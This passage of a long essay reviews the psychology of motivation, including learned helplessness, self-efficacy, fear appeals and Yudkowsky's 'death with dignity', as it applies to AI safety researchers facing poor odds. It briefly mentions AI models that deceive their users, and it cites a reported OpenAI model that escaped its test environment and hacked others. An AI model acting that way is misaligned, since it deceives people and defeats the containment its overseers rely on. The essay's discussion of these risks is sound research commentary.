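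From research on rats, Baratta and colleagues infer that therapy should teach people to work out which of their actions make a difference instead of drilling good habits, though they call the step from rats to people speculative. *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* offers limited support from brain scans of healthy adults. It links expecting control to a similar region, but it is still uncertain which part of the human prefrontal cortex corresponds to the one in rats.

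### Low odds with some control

Under the original theory, a discouraged researcher would have to unlearn the belief that her actions make no difference, but under the new one, she may be missing experiences in which they visibly do. Safety research can supply some of these experiences, such as when she changes how she trains a model and it stops deceiving its users. In rats, control over one kind of stress protected against others, including attacks by another rat. Success in small experiments might conceivably help someone keep working on a much larger problem, though nobody has tested this.

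The researcher in the earlier example thought that her career would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 10% to 10.01%. The dogs had 64 shocks to find out whether the panel worked, but she cannot learn from experience whether she has any control over the catastrophe. Detecting such a small difference by conventional statistical standards would take about 140 million histories with her career and 140 million without it, but she will observe only one. By Maier and Seligman's definition she has some control, but she can believe this only because of an argument. She can also come to believe from an argument that she has none, as Hiroto's participants apparently did from his instructions about chance.

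Her beliefs about who has control also matter. She may think that governments could prevent a catastrophe but that neither she nor her colleagues can influence them. Abramson and colleagues judge helplessness by comparing people with relevant others, usually their peers. Her peers are as powerless as she is, so the theory predicts that she will stop trying without thinking less of herself. She might seem content, and a questionnaire about self-esteem or burnout could miss the problem.

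## Self-efficacy: belief in one's own ability when the outcome looks bad

The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people don't always give up when they get no results. He thought those who are confident in their abilities often try harder or set out to change whatever is stopping them.

### Being able to do the work and expecting it to succeed

Most earlier studies of expectations had asked people whether they hoped for a good result. In *Self-efficacy*, Bandura (1977) distinguished these hopes from self-efficacy, people's confidence in what they can do. He defined outcome expectancy as a person's estimate that a given action will lead to a certain result. A smoker can be certain that quitting would improve his health and still doubt that he can quit. Bandura argued that knowing the benefits of an action does not change the behavior of someone who seriously doubts he can take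 it.

Outcome expectancy in Bandura's sense concerns a particular action, so p(doom) does not measure it. A researcher might put p(doom) at 90% and still be sure that a given experiment will show whether a monitoring tool works.

People who believe in their own ability often expect a good outcome too. In *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, Bandura (1982) gives the example of drivers on a winding mountain road, who expect a wreck if they doubt their driving and a fine view if they trust it. But someone can trust their ability and still expect a bad outcome when results depend only loosely on how well they perform, as when a biased employer rewards the same work differently. This can also happen in AI safety, where a researcher can do excellent work that a company then ignores.

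According to Bandura, self-efficacy affects whether people start, how hard they work and how long they persist. He tested this on people with severe phobias. In one experiment, participants mastered increasingly frightening tasks. The researchers measured their self-efficacy after each task and stopped when it reached an assigned level, which was low, medium or high. Participants with higher self-efficacy then completed more of the tasks they feared, but they had also had more practice.

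In another experiment, participants watched someone else deal with the thing they feared, without any practice of their own, until their self-efficacy reached either a low or a medium level. The medium group again managed more. However, the person they watched demonstrated effective techniques, so this may be partly because the medium group had learned more.

Bandura also describes experiments by Weinberg and colleagues, who misled people about their physical abilities before an endurance contest. People with lower self-efficacy showed less endurance. This is better evidence that confidence itself affects effort, since the false information didn't change anyone's skills. But the participants competed for only minutes, so the experiments don't show whether confidence sustains effort over years.

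Condiotte and Lichtenstein asked people at the end of a smoking cessation program how well they could resist smoking in various situations. Their answers predicted who would relapse months later, how soon, and where they would first slip. After a slip, confident people tended to regain control, while less confident people relapsed completely. The participants may simply have known their own weaknesses, so the study doesn't show that giving them more confidence would have kept them from smoking.

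### Where self-efficacy comes from

Bandura named four sources of self-efficacy: succeeding at something (mastery), watching others, persuasion, and the state of one's body. Doctors use all four to help people recover from heart attacks. Many patients avoid exertion long after their heart has healed because they believe it is still too weak. Hard exercise on a treadmill lets them succeed at something they feared, and former patients who lead active lives set an example. Doctors can also tell them what they are capable of and explain that a racing heart during exercise does not mean another heart attack is coming.

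Mastery, or past success, has the strongest effect on self-efficacy. In Bandura's studies of people afraid of snakes, practicing with a therapist's help raised self-efficacy more than watching or imagining other people, or learning to relax. *Unique effects and moderators of effects of sources on self-efficacy*, a meta-analysis, reports that past success was the main influence in every group it examined. The sources it covered explained only 22% of the variation in self-efficacy in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, compared with 37% in other fields.

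Repeated failure lowers self-efficacy, especially when it comes early and people can't blame it on bad circumstances or a lack of effort. After many successes, an occasional failure does less harm, and overcoming one through hard work can make a person more persistent. Success can also lower self-efficacy, as it did for some of Bandura's participants who noticed something intimidating while completing a task. A safety researcher might react similarly if her test worked but revealed that a model was better at deception than she had thought.

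People gain confidence when they see others like themselves succeed, and lose it when they see people they consider equally able try hard and fail. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for a superintelligence could therefore discourage researchers who think they are no more capable than he is. Persuasion alone has limited lasting effects, and works best on people who already have some reason to think they can succeed. People also tend to take a pounding heart as a sign that they can't cope, though experienced actors interpret nerves before a play as normal.

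Small goals give people more chances to succeed. Bandura and Dale Schunk studied children who were far behind in mathematics and had no interest in it. Some worked toward a series of nearby goals, some toward one distant goal, and some without any goal. Those with nearby goals progressed quickly, became much more confident, and later chose to solve more problems in their free time. The distant goal had no demonstrable effect. By this logic, researchers should break the very distant goal of preventing an AI catastrophe into smaller ones. However, nobody knows whether the steps available to them lead to safe superintelligence, whereas the children's teachers knew which steps lead to competence in arithmetic.

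### How closely confidence and performance are linked

People with higher self-efficacy usually perform better. *Exploring the relationship between self-efficacy, social support, academic anxiety, and academic outcomes* (2025) combines 95 samples totaling 49,072 students and reports a correlation of 0.354 between self-efficacy and academic results, so self-efficacy accounts for about an eighth of the variation in results. The correlation varies widely between studies. The paper cites one that found a correlation of only 0.09 in geography and another that found up to 0.47 among junior high school students.

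Older reviews agree that self-efficacy and performance are positively linked. Multon, Brown and Lent combined 36 studies of students in 1991, and Stajkovic and Luthans reviewed research on job performance in 1998. Agility Visual's *What is self-efficacy?* reports that the 1998 review found a 28% gain in performance. That figure comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't mean that boosting a worker's confidence would raise her performance by 28%.

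Ability could explain much of the link between self-efficacy and performance, since able people tend to have succeeded before and to be confident as a result. In research on work, self-efficacy adds relatively little to predictions of performance once researchers account for intelligence, personality and experience. It improves predictions for simple tasks rather than complex ones, which is a reason not to expect too much from self-efficacy in AI safety research.

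### When more confidence means less effort

Comparing different people cannot show what happens when one person's self-efficacy rises. A strong chess player is usually more confident than a weak one and usually wins when they play. But on a day when the strong player feels especially sure of winning, she may check her moves less carefully.

Jeffrey Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University, argued that this happens in general. His argument comes from control theory, the feedback model that Carver and Scheier used to explain giving up. Someone who feels more capable may think she is closer to her goal than she is and stop working too soon.

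Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, had undergraduates play Mastermind, a game in which players try to work out a hidden pattern of colors, using feedback on each guess to rule out other patterns. In the first study, the researchers manipulated the self-efficacy of 43 of the 87 players, and higher self-efficacy led to worse performance in the next game. In the second, 104 players reported their self-efficacy between games. Higher self-efficacy made them overconfident that they had used the feedback properly, and they made more errors of logic.

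Players who were more confident on average still did better on average. Vancouver gives a correlation of 0.54 in *Response to Bandura*. So in the same game, confidence was positively linked to performance across players but negatively linked to it within each player.

Bandura disputed the negative link for years. Bandura and Locke (2003), in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited*, replied that nine meta-analyses contradicted the idea that belief in one's own abilities is "self-debilitating". This reply is weaker than it looks, because a positive link across people is compatible with a negative one within each person, as the Mastermind results show. In a longer critique in 2012, Bandura objected, among other things, that Mastermind is a guessing game and that players cannot build on earlier games because each new pattern is random.

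Vancouver answered that some people are consistently better at Mastermind than others, which could not happen in a game of pure chance, and that the method for finding the pattern stays the same. He rejected 15 of the 20 faults Bandura listed and accepted the other five as true but trivial. He also acknowledged that it is an open question whether the effect occurs in tasks where people build on earlier work. AI safety research is mostly work of that kind, so Bandura's objection matters here even if the Mastermind results are sound.

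One of Vancouver's studies was closer to ordinary work. In *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, Vancouver and Kendall (2006) asked students, generally two days before an exam, what grade they would get if they took it right away and how long they planned to study. When students felt better prepared, they were less motivated and did worse. Vancouver accepted, among other faults, that the study relied on students' own later reports of how long they had studied.

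Bandura himself described something similar in 1982. He wrote that people who feel supremely capable see little need to prepare, and cited Gavriel Salomon's research on how children learn from different media. Confident children put a lot of effort into material they thought was difficult, but they put little effort into material they thought was easy and learned less from it. Bandura recommended a strong belief that one can withstand failure, combined with some uncertainty about the task. Defensive pessimists may get that uncertainty from their low expectations, though Bandura warned against fundamental doubts about one's abilities.

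Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Within-Person Self-Efficacy Domain*, combined studies that had followed the same people over time. A rise in a person's self-efficacy had a correlation of 0.23 with later performance, but this fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant when they controlled for steady trends over time. They needed this control because people who practice a task usually become both better at it and more confident, so the two would rise together even if confidence had no effect. With the same control, the correlation between past performance and later self-efficacy fell only from 0.40 to 0.30. They concluded that self-efficacy is mainly a product of past performance rather than a cause of future performance.

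*Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* reports that, in both classroom exams and a computerized learning task, better performance led to higher self-efficacy, but higher self-efficacy did not improve performance.

These results fit Vancouver's view better than Bandura's, but an average near zero does not show that self-efficacy harms performance. Bandura also pointed out in 1982 that past performance depends partly on earlier self-efficacy, which complicates this kind of analysis. If a student's confidence in September helps her improve by November, controlling for that improvement could hide some of the benefit of her confidence.

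### Deciding to start and deciding how hard to work

Confidence may affect starting a task and working at it differently. Beck and Schmidt (2018), in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, describe an experiment by Vancouver and two colleagues in which people had three minutes to click on as many moving squares as they could. Before each square appeared, participants learned its size and chose how long to spend on it, from zero to ten seconds. The smaller the square, the less confident they were and the more often they skipped it. But when they attempted a small square, they gave it more time than a large one.

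Brehm's theory predicts this pattern. But the researchers changed participants' confidence by changing the size of the squares, and smaller squares take longer to hit. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of changing confidence alone.

Putting in less effort can be sensible when time is short. In Beck and Schmidt's study of a mathematics test, people spent less time on problems they felt confident about, most clearly when time was scarce. Those who spent a moderate amount of time on each problem scored highest overall, because extra time on one problem left less for the others. When Beck and Schmidt manipulated self-efficacy in a second study, people also used it to divide their effort between tasks. In *Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance* (2014), an experiment that compared different people, higher self-efficacy lowered motivation and the quality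 of the work but increased the number of tasks people took on.

A confident newcomer might therefore be more likely to apply for a job in AI safety but, once hired, spend less time checking each result. Someone who doubts her abilities might never apply, even though she would have checked her work carefully. A survey of people in the field would miss her, so it could make self-doubt look more useful than it is.

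These experiments provide less evidence about persistence. Beck and Schmidt cite earlier studies in which people with higher self-efficacy persisted longer at difficult and even impossible goals. That persistence could help a pessimist or waste their time, depending on whether the goal really is impossible.

### When good work brings no result

In his 1982 paper, Bandura combined the two beliefs to predict how people act and feel. The responses in the table are close to his wording.

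| | The person expects good work to bring results | The person expects no results |
|---|---|---|
| High self-efficacy | Assured action | Social activism, protest, grievance, changing the environment |
| Low self-efficacy | Self-devaluation, despondency | Resignation, apathy |

People who doubt their own ability are more despondent when they see effort pay off for people like them, because they blame themselves. When nobody succeeds, they become apathetic instead.

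Bandura wrote cautiously that confident people who get no results "will not necessarily cease behaving". He expected them to intensify their efforts and, if necessary, try to change the environment through protest and collective action. If change proved difficult and they had somewhere better to go, he expected them to leave. He did not describe them continuing the same work indefinitely without results.

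In Bandura's account, people who protest still think some results are possible. He distinguished control over outcomes from control over the social systems that determine them. A worker who expects no reward for good work under the current rules may still think a strike could change them. Her outcome expectancy is low for good work and higher for striking.

This helps explain why Bandura and Abramson predict different things. A worker with an unfair employer can protest or try to change the rules, but the father of a child with an incurable disease can do neither, however capable he is. An AI safety researcher who thinks that nobody can solve alignment in time is more like the father, at least where research is concerned. One who thinks that good research could succeed but that companies will ignore it is more like the worker. If she is confident in her abilities, Bandura's theory predicts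 that she will turn to advocacy or policy, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did when it moved away from technical research, or leave for another field.

Training may help people who give up because they doubt their ability, but those who give up despite being confident need someone to act on their results.

Bandura's 1982 evidence supports only part of the table. He cited several surveys in which people with a greater sense of efficacy were more inclined to activism, but admitted that much of this research used very general measures that often mixed different beliefs. To test the predictions properly, researchers would need to measure self-efficacy and outcome expectancy separately and compare all four groups. They cannot tell from a link between confidence and activism whether confident people protest because their ordinary efforts have failed or because they are more active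 in general.

### Acting as part of a group

Some goals, such as getting two governments to sign a treaty, are beyond what any individual can achieve alone. In *Social cognitive theory*, Bandura distinguishes acting oneself from getting others to act on one's behalf (*proxy agency*) and from acting together (*collective agency*). Collective efficacy is a group's shared belief that it can do what its goal requires. Bandura expected it to affect what a group chooses to do, how hard its members try, and how long they persist without results. He thought it grows out of self-efficacy, because people who all doubt themselves are unlikely to become confident as a group.

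A person can believe that her group can succeed without believing that it needs her. Suppose a campaign succeeds if at least 100 people take part. If 150 others have already committed, everyone can be confident of success, but one more volunteer makes no difference, just as she would make none if only 20 had. Her participation changes the result only if exactly 99 others take part, so her belief that it matters should be strongest when the result is in doubt and the numbers look close. Most real causes have no such sharp threshold, but the example shows why raising collective efficacy could backfire if it convinces people that the group will manage without them.

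Bandura argued that the evidence contradicts the common assumption that protest comes from despair. In the studies he reviewed, the people who took forceful action were the more able members of disadvantaged groups, whose earlier efforts had met with at least some success. Protesters were generally better educated than people who stayed out, had more pride in themselves and believed more strongly that they could influence events in their own lives. In many countries, university students rather than the poorest people led protest movements.

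These studies compared people who had chosen to protest with people who hadn't, so they can't show that confidence led people to protest. Students may have more free time and less to lose than poor workers with children. Taking part in a successful protest could also make people more confident. Bandura noted that people who start a movement usually differ from those who join later, so a description of its founders may not fit most of its members.

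People can also join a cause whose chances are poor. The activists Bandura describes had reason to think that forceful group action could bring some change, a much weaker belief than expecting to win. Someone who gives a movement a 10% chance of reaching its final goal could still expect it to win a smaller concession next year. In his 1977 paper, Bandura suggests another reason to continue. People set standards for their own performance and are dissatisfied until they meet them, so a person can persist because she would think less of herself if she stopped. This motive depends much more on what she does than on whether the cause succeeds.

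In 1982, Bandura worried that collective efficacy was declining just as people needed it more, though he did not measure any decline. He blamed technologies that most people neither understand nor think they can influence, bureaucracies that hide who is responsible, and groups that pursue narrow interests instead of a common goal. As a result, he wrote, most people grudgingly leave control to technical specialists and public officials.

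Suzanne Miller and colleagues led some people to believe that they were better than others at coping with a threat, and led other people to believe that they were worse. The first group dealt with the threat themselves, while the second readily let someone else do it. People who doubt their technical ability might likewise leave AI safety to others, even if they think a catastrophe is likely and could do useful work to prevent it.

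## Fear appeals: when frightening messages lead to action

Warnings about AI are generally *fear appeals*, messages that describe a threat in order to make people act against it. Bandura's work suggests that frightened people who doubt their own ability may leave someone else to deal with the threat, so fear alone might not be enough to make them act. Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns, and still disagree about how frightening messages affect people who see no good way to respond.

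### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Early researchers thought of fear as a drive that pushes people to do whatever promises relief, though people can get relief without becoming safer. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarizes research from 1953 in which Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions to alarming messages. People stop paying attention, turn against the messenger, or avoid the subject by forgetting what they heard and playing down the threat. Janis and others concluded that a terrifying message should work less well than a moderately frightening one.

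In 1970 Howard Leventhal distinguished between *danger control*, in which people try to reduce the threat, and *fear control*, in which they try to reduce the feeling. For example, if a leaflet warns students that HPV, a common virus, can cause cancer, and urges them to get vaccinated, a frightened student can book an appointment, or she can throw the leaflet away and think about something else. Either response may make her feel better, but she has to get vaccinated to lower her risk.

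Later theories tried to predict which she would do. Ronald Rogers's *protection motivation theory* explains her reaction by two judgments, one about the threat and one about the recommended response. She judges the threat by how serious the cancer would be and how likely she is to get it. Her judgment of the recommended response depends on *response efficacy*, the belief that the vaccine works, and on self-efficacy, which here means her confidence that she can find a clinic and cope with the needle. Response efficacy is close to Bandura's outcome expectancy.

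Kim Witte's *extended parallel process model*, published in 1992, combines these judgments with Leventhal's two kinds of control. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger*, Witte also brought fear itself back into a theory that had come to focus on reasoning. In Witte's model, people judge the threat first, and consider the response only if the threat worries them. The student could therefore react in four ways:

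| | She thinks the vaccine works and she can get it | She doubts one or both |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the cancer is serious and could happen to her | Danger control: she books an appointment | Fear control: she avoids the subject, or decides that the campaign is exaggerating |
| She thinks the risk is trivial or remote | She could easily get vaccinated but sees no reason to | She ignores the message |

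The model implies that making the threat more frightening makes a student who trusts the vaccine more likely to book an appointment, and one who doesn't more likely to avoid thinking about the subject.

In AI safety, a person with a high p(doom) belongs in the top row, and her column depends on whether she thinks any available response works and is within her ability. Gowers's years of avoiding the subject of extinction risk look a little like fear control, although what he feared was a moral duty. But the label is easy to misuse. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists rejecting and minimizing the message among the signs of fear control, but someone who dismisses a warning about AI may be doing so either to defend herself against fear or because she finds the evidence weak.

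### What the experiments found, and why reviewers disagree

Witte and Mike Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones did. Strong appeals changed behavior most when the message also conveyed high efficacy, and produced the most defensiveness when it conveyed low efficacy.

A much larger review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), found more support for fear appeals. It combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of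 the comparison group.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 when they told people that they could carry out the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when they said neither. They concluded that such statements help but that fear appeals work without them, and they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

They also found no sign of the effect Janis had predicted, that people shut out the most terrifying messages. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with an uncertainty range from −0.34 to 0.24). A modest effect in either direction is still possible.

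These averages hide large differences between experiments. Tannenbaum and colleagues list the effect of fear in every sample, and some researchers had tested the same frightening message with and without an efficacy statement:

| Aim of the message | Participants in each comparison | Effect of fear without an efficacy statement | Effect of fear with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting people with bulimia to seek help | 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
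| Preventing HIV | 30 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Getting smokers to quit | 277 or 278 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Getting women to exercise | 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

The top three rows fit Witte's model. In the exercise study, however, fear worked at least as well when the researchers left efficacy out. In another group of that study, women read only that they were able to exercise, and the effect of fear disappeared (−0.11). Most of these comparisons included so few people that chance could explain much of the variation.

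Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, thought that poorly designed studies were causing the confusion. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently, with participants in each of the four combinations, and that measured subsequent behavior. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and efficacy changed behavior only when threat was high (by 0.71). They recommended using threatening messages only after a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

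The two reviews reached different conclusions largely because they included different studies. For example, Tannenbaum and colleagues would include an experiment that shows one group a frightening film about smoking and another a mild one, then asks everyone whether they intend to quit. Peters and colleagues would reject it, both because it varies only the threat and because it measures intention instead of behavior.

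The choice of outcome probably explains less of the disagreement than one might expect, because Tannenbaum and colleagues also analyzed attitudes, intentions and behavior separately and got results consistent with the combined ones. Their treatment of efficacy matters more, because they mostly compared messages that contained an efficacy statement with messages from other experiments that didn't, and those experiments may also have differed in topic, audience and quality. Peters and colleagues compared people within the same experiment, which is a cleaner test. But they had only six studies, and failing to detect an effect of threat at low efficacy doesn't prove that there is none.

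People may also already know how to respond to a threat, and that the response works, without the message telling them. Most smokers know that quitting would improve their health, and most drivers can fasten a seat belt. That would explain why fear worked without efficacy statements in the larger review. A member of the public who has just learned that AI might cause human extinction has no such knowledge. For AI, the results of Peters and colleagues therefore seem the safer guide, despite the small number of studies.

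According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Gerjo Kok and colleagues revived the dispute over fear appeals in 2018 by arguing that such messages work only in very rare cases, which drew replies from both sides. Among health organizations, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

Researchers mostly measure attitudes and intentions, which are easier to measure than behavior, but more research on behavior would help. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of those studies checked whether people got vaccinated. It found no difference in tetanus vaccinations between people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal and people who saw one without.

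### Threats that no individual can remove

A vaccine protects the person who gets it, but eating less meat to slow climate change gives a person almost no protection, because the climate depends on what billions of other people do. For threats like climate change, response efficacy depends on collective efficacy and on how much difference people believe their own actions make.

The largest test of frightening messages about a shared threat covered 63 countries. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One intervention used the "doom and gloom" style common in writing about climate change. Participants saw pictures and read that the climate was changing faster than scientists had thought and that rising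 seas were far from the worst danger.

Afterward, everyone rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. They could then do a tedious task to have real trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight. Participants could stop at any time, and half finished all eight pages.

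The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. The increase extended to people who doubted climate change. But people who read the message planted fewer trees than the control group, a task that takes more effort than sharing, which takes a few seconds. The message also reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

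Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid descriptions of the consequences may have made planting a tree seem futile, and they connect this with learned helplessness. Participants did control whether a tree got planted, so any helplessness would have been about whether the tree mattered. That doubt would have been reasonable, since the team estimates that the 333,333 trees it planted will, when fully grown, absorb about as much carbon dioxide each year as the energy use of 1,260 American homes produces.

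People may simply have run out of patience. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, while the control group had to spend only ten seconds on its passage. One of these interventions invited people to work together, and another asked them to write a letter to a child who would read it as an adult. Neither was gloomy, so fatigue explains their results better than helplessness does. When the researchers adjusted for time, some interventions still seemed to reduce tree planting, but five others now seemed to increase it. This exploratory adjustment can't fully separate the two explanations, because participants had some control over how long they spent.

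Another of the 11 interventions tried to raise collective efficacy by describing successes such as the recovery of the ozone layer and local protests that led governors in the American Midwest to build a charging network for electric cars. It increased belief in climate change, even among skeptics, and support for climate policies among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately. Its participants didn't plant more trees than the control group, and neither did those in any other intervention before the adjustment for time.

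A later tournament of the same kind had more success in changing behavior. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that some strategies worked, but telling people their own carbon footprint, which environmental agencies widely promote, did not. A footprint shows people their share of a problem without giving them much reason to think they can solve it, though it isn't a message of doom.

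### Messages about AI catastrophe

Experiments on AI messages have so far mostly measured what people think. The University of Zurich describes three online experiments, involving 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, from the paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about harms it causes today. The researchers found that talk of extinction doesn't distract people from present problems. This answers a common objection to warnings about extinction, but it doesn't show that the warnings lead anyone to act.

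*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) comes closer to measuring action. It reports that, among messages tested on 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Witte's model may explain why. Parents can easily picture a chatbot harming their child and can do something about it at home, whereas extinction may seem remote and beyond their control. People might also find extinction harder to believe.

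People may accept a warning of catastrophe more readily when it comes at the end of a longer story. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. According to *Engagious' Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one sequence won all four groups over to safety rules. It began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. These were focus groups, which can suggest messages to test but can't measure how well they work.

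A longer and more demanding message can change estimates a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports how the Harvard audience's answers changed. The event, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, included a debate and questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because almost everyone already agreed. There was no comparison group. The survey also had no questions about what people intended to do, so the higher estimates could have led them to volunteer or to give up.

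The change depended on how much people already knew. Among those with little knowledge, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. Field also had AI experts read texts on AI safety, but their concern rose only slightly, and the increase could have been chance. People who have already thought about the arguments seem hard to frighten further, so experiments on the public are probably a poor guide to how AI safety researchers respond to warnings.

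### People who already accept the threat

Some health experiments tested people who were already doing what the message recommended, such as women who regularly checked their breasts for lumps. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 30 such samples, and fear appeals worked about as well on them (an effect size of 0.34) as on people who had not yet started (0.30). Reminding committed people of a danger therefore needn't discourage them, at least when they have a response they trust.

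Duration seems to matter more. Fear appeals had about twice the effect on one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), as on repeated ones, such as exercising (0.21). The effects didn't clearly fade with time, and were still positive in the 27 samples measured more than two weeks later. But no experiment here followed people for nearly as long as a research career.

The experiments also used single messages that the researchers chose. People in AI safety hear about the danger constantly, from colleagues and in their own work, and most of them sought the subject out. Nobody has tested whether repeated warnings keep such people working, wear them down or stop affecting them.

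If Witte's model applies to them, two researchers with the same p(doom) could respond very differently. One who thinks her methods might work would try to reduce the danger. One who doubts that anything will work might quit, or he might stay and control his fear by choosing comfortable problems that have little to do with catastrophe. If he stayed, he could still work hard, so a survey of hours worked or years in the field would not reveal the difference. Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post gave people who already accepted the threat an even bleaker view of their chances, but readers' reactions can't replace a controlled experiment.

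## "Death with dignity" and "playing to your outs": changing the goal when the odds are poor

Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post combined a terrible forecast with a proposal for how to keep working despite it. Soon afterward Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, suggested "playing to your outs", an idea from card games, as an alternative. Both men wanted people to do whatever makes survival more likely. They disagreed about what goal people should have in mind, which matters if the wrong one makes them stop working.

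### What Yudkowsky proposed

In the post, dated April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment. Even excellent work can then seem pointless, because a chance that rounds to 0% may still round to 0% after it doubles. He suggested that people aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by the log odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds earns one point, however low they were. People can earn points even if everyone dies, so he thought dignity was safer to set one's heart on than survival.

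Yudkowsky gave the example of Chris Olah's research on what happens inside AI systems. He expected it to produce, at best, a speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive people, which managers would ignore. The research would then have failed to secure survival but still earned a little dignity, because humanity would have come closer to surviving than if nobody had looked for the danger.

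He also had a practical reason. He thought he was bound to be wrong about some things, and although most surprises would make matters worse, one might make alignment easier. People who had kept improving the odds would be ready to take advantage of it.

The date and title both caused confusion. The title presented the idea as a new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. At the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "of course", then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true. A colleague later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, that only the title and that answer were jokes. The pessimism was sincere, though Yudkowsky did not mean 0% literally. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity.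 They didn't all share his forecast either. Five people at MIRI who answered a survey a year earlier had put the risk at from 66% to 98%.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* compares Yudkowsky's proposal, which is to change the goal, with two other ways to avoid giving up. People could change their psychology so that poor odds no longer discourage them, but this is very hard. Or they could persuade themselves that success is likely. The argument for changing the goal instead is that one false belief leads to others. A researcher who persuades herself that her method will probably work may also conclude that nobody needs a second method or a treaty. If she changes her goal, her forecasts can stay accurate. A comment under the post compares someone who does this to soldiers in a hopeless battle, who resolve to fight to the last breath without expecting a miracle.

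### What a point of dignity is worth

The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving. Doubling the odds adds 1 to their logarithm in base 2, so Yudkowsky's point equals one *bit*. The table shows how one bit changes the probability.

| Chance of survival (P) | Odds | Chance after one bit | Gain in percentage points | P × (1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
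| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1.98% | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 94.7% | 4.7 | 0.09 |

A bit is a doubling of the odds of survival, and it raises the probability of survival by about 17 times as many percentage points when that probability starts at 50% as when it starts at 1%. Humanity would need between six and seven bits to get from 1% to 50%, and about ten to get there from 0.1%.

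A whole bit is a large step, so the gains in the table are lopsided. For small improvements there is an exact rule. If L is the natural logarithm of the odds, then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), and the slope of P against L is P × (1 − P)

Atkinson's curve has the same shape, but it describes motivation, whereas the slope shows how much a small gain in log odds raises the probability of survival. A researcher could accept that her work adds little to that probability when it is 1% and still feel as motivated as before.

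Counting in bits is most useful if a given piece of work adds about the same number of them whatever the starting odds. One alignment researcher, who disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's forecast, gave a reason to think it might. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research passes some threshold, and uncertainty about that quality follows a logistic curve, which resembles a bell curve with fatter tails. Then

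L = (expected quality − threshold) / spread

Raising the expected quality by one unit adds the same amount to L wherever the threshold is. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree on how much a result helps, even if they disagree about how much more humanity needs. In his example, a great success might cut an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. Both changes are roughly one bit, even though the pessimist's looks trivial.

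The result depends on the shape of the curve. With an ordinary bell curve, the same small improvement would add about 1.7 times as much log odds at 1% as at 50%. Nobody knows which curve is right, so the argument makes counting in bits reasonable but doesn't prove it correct.

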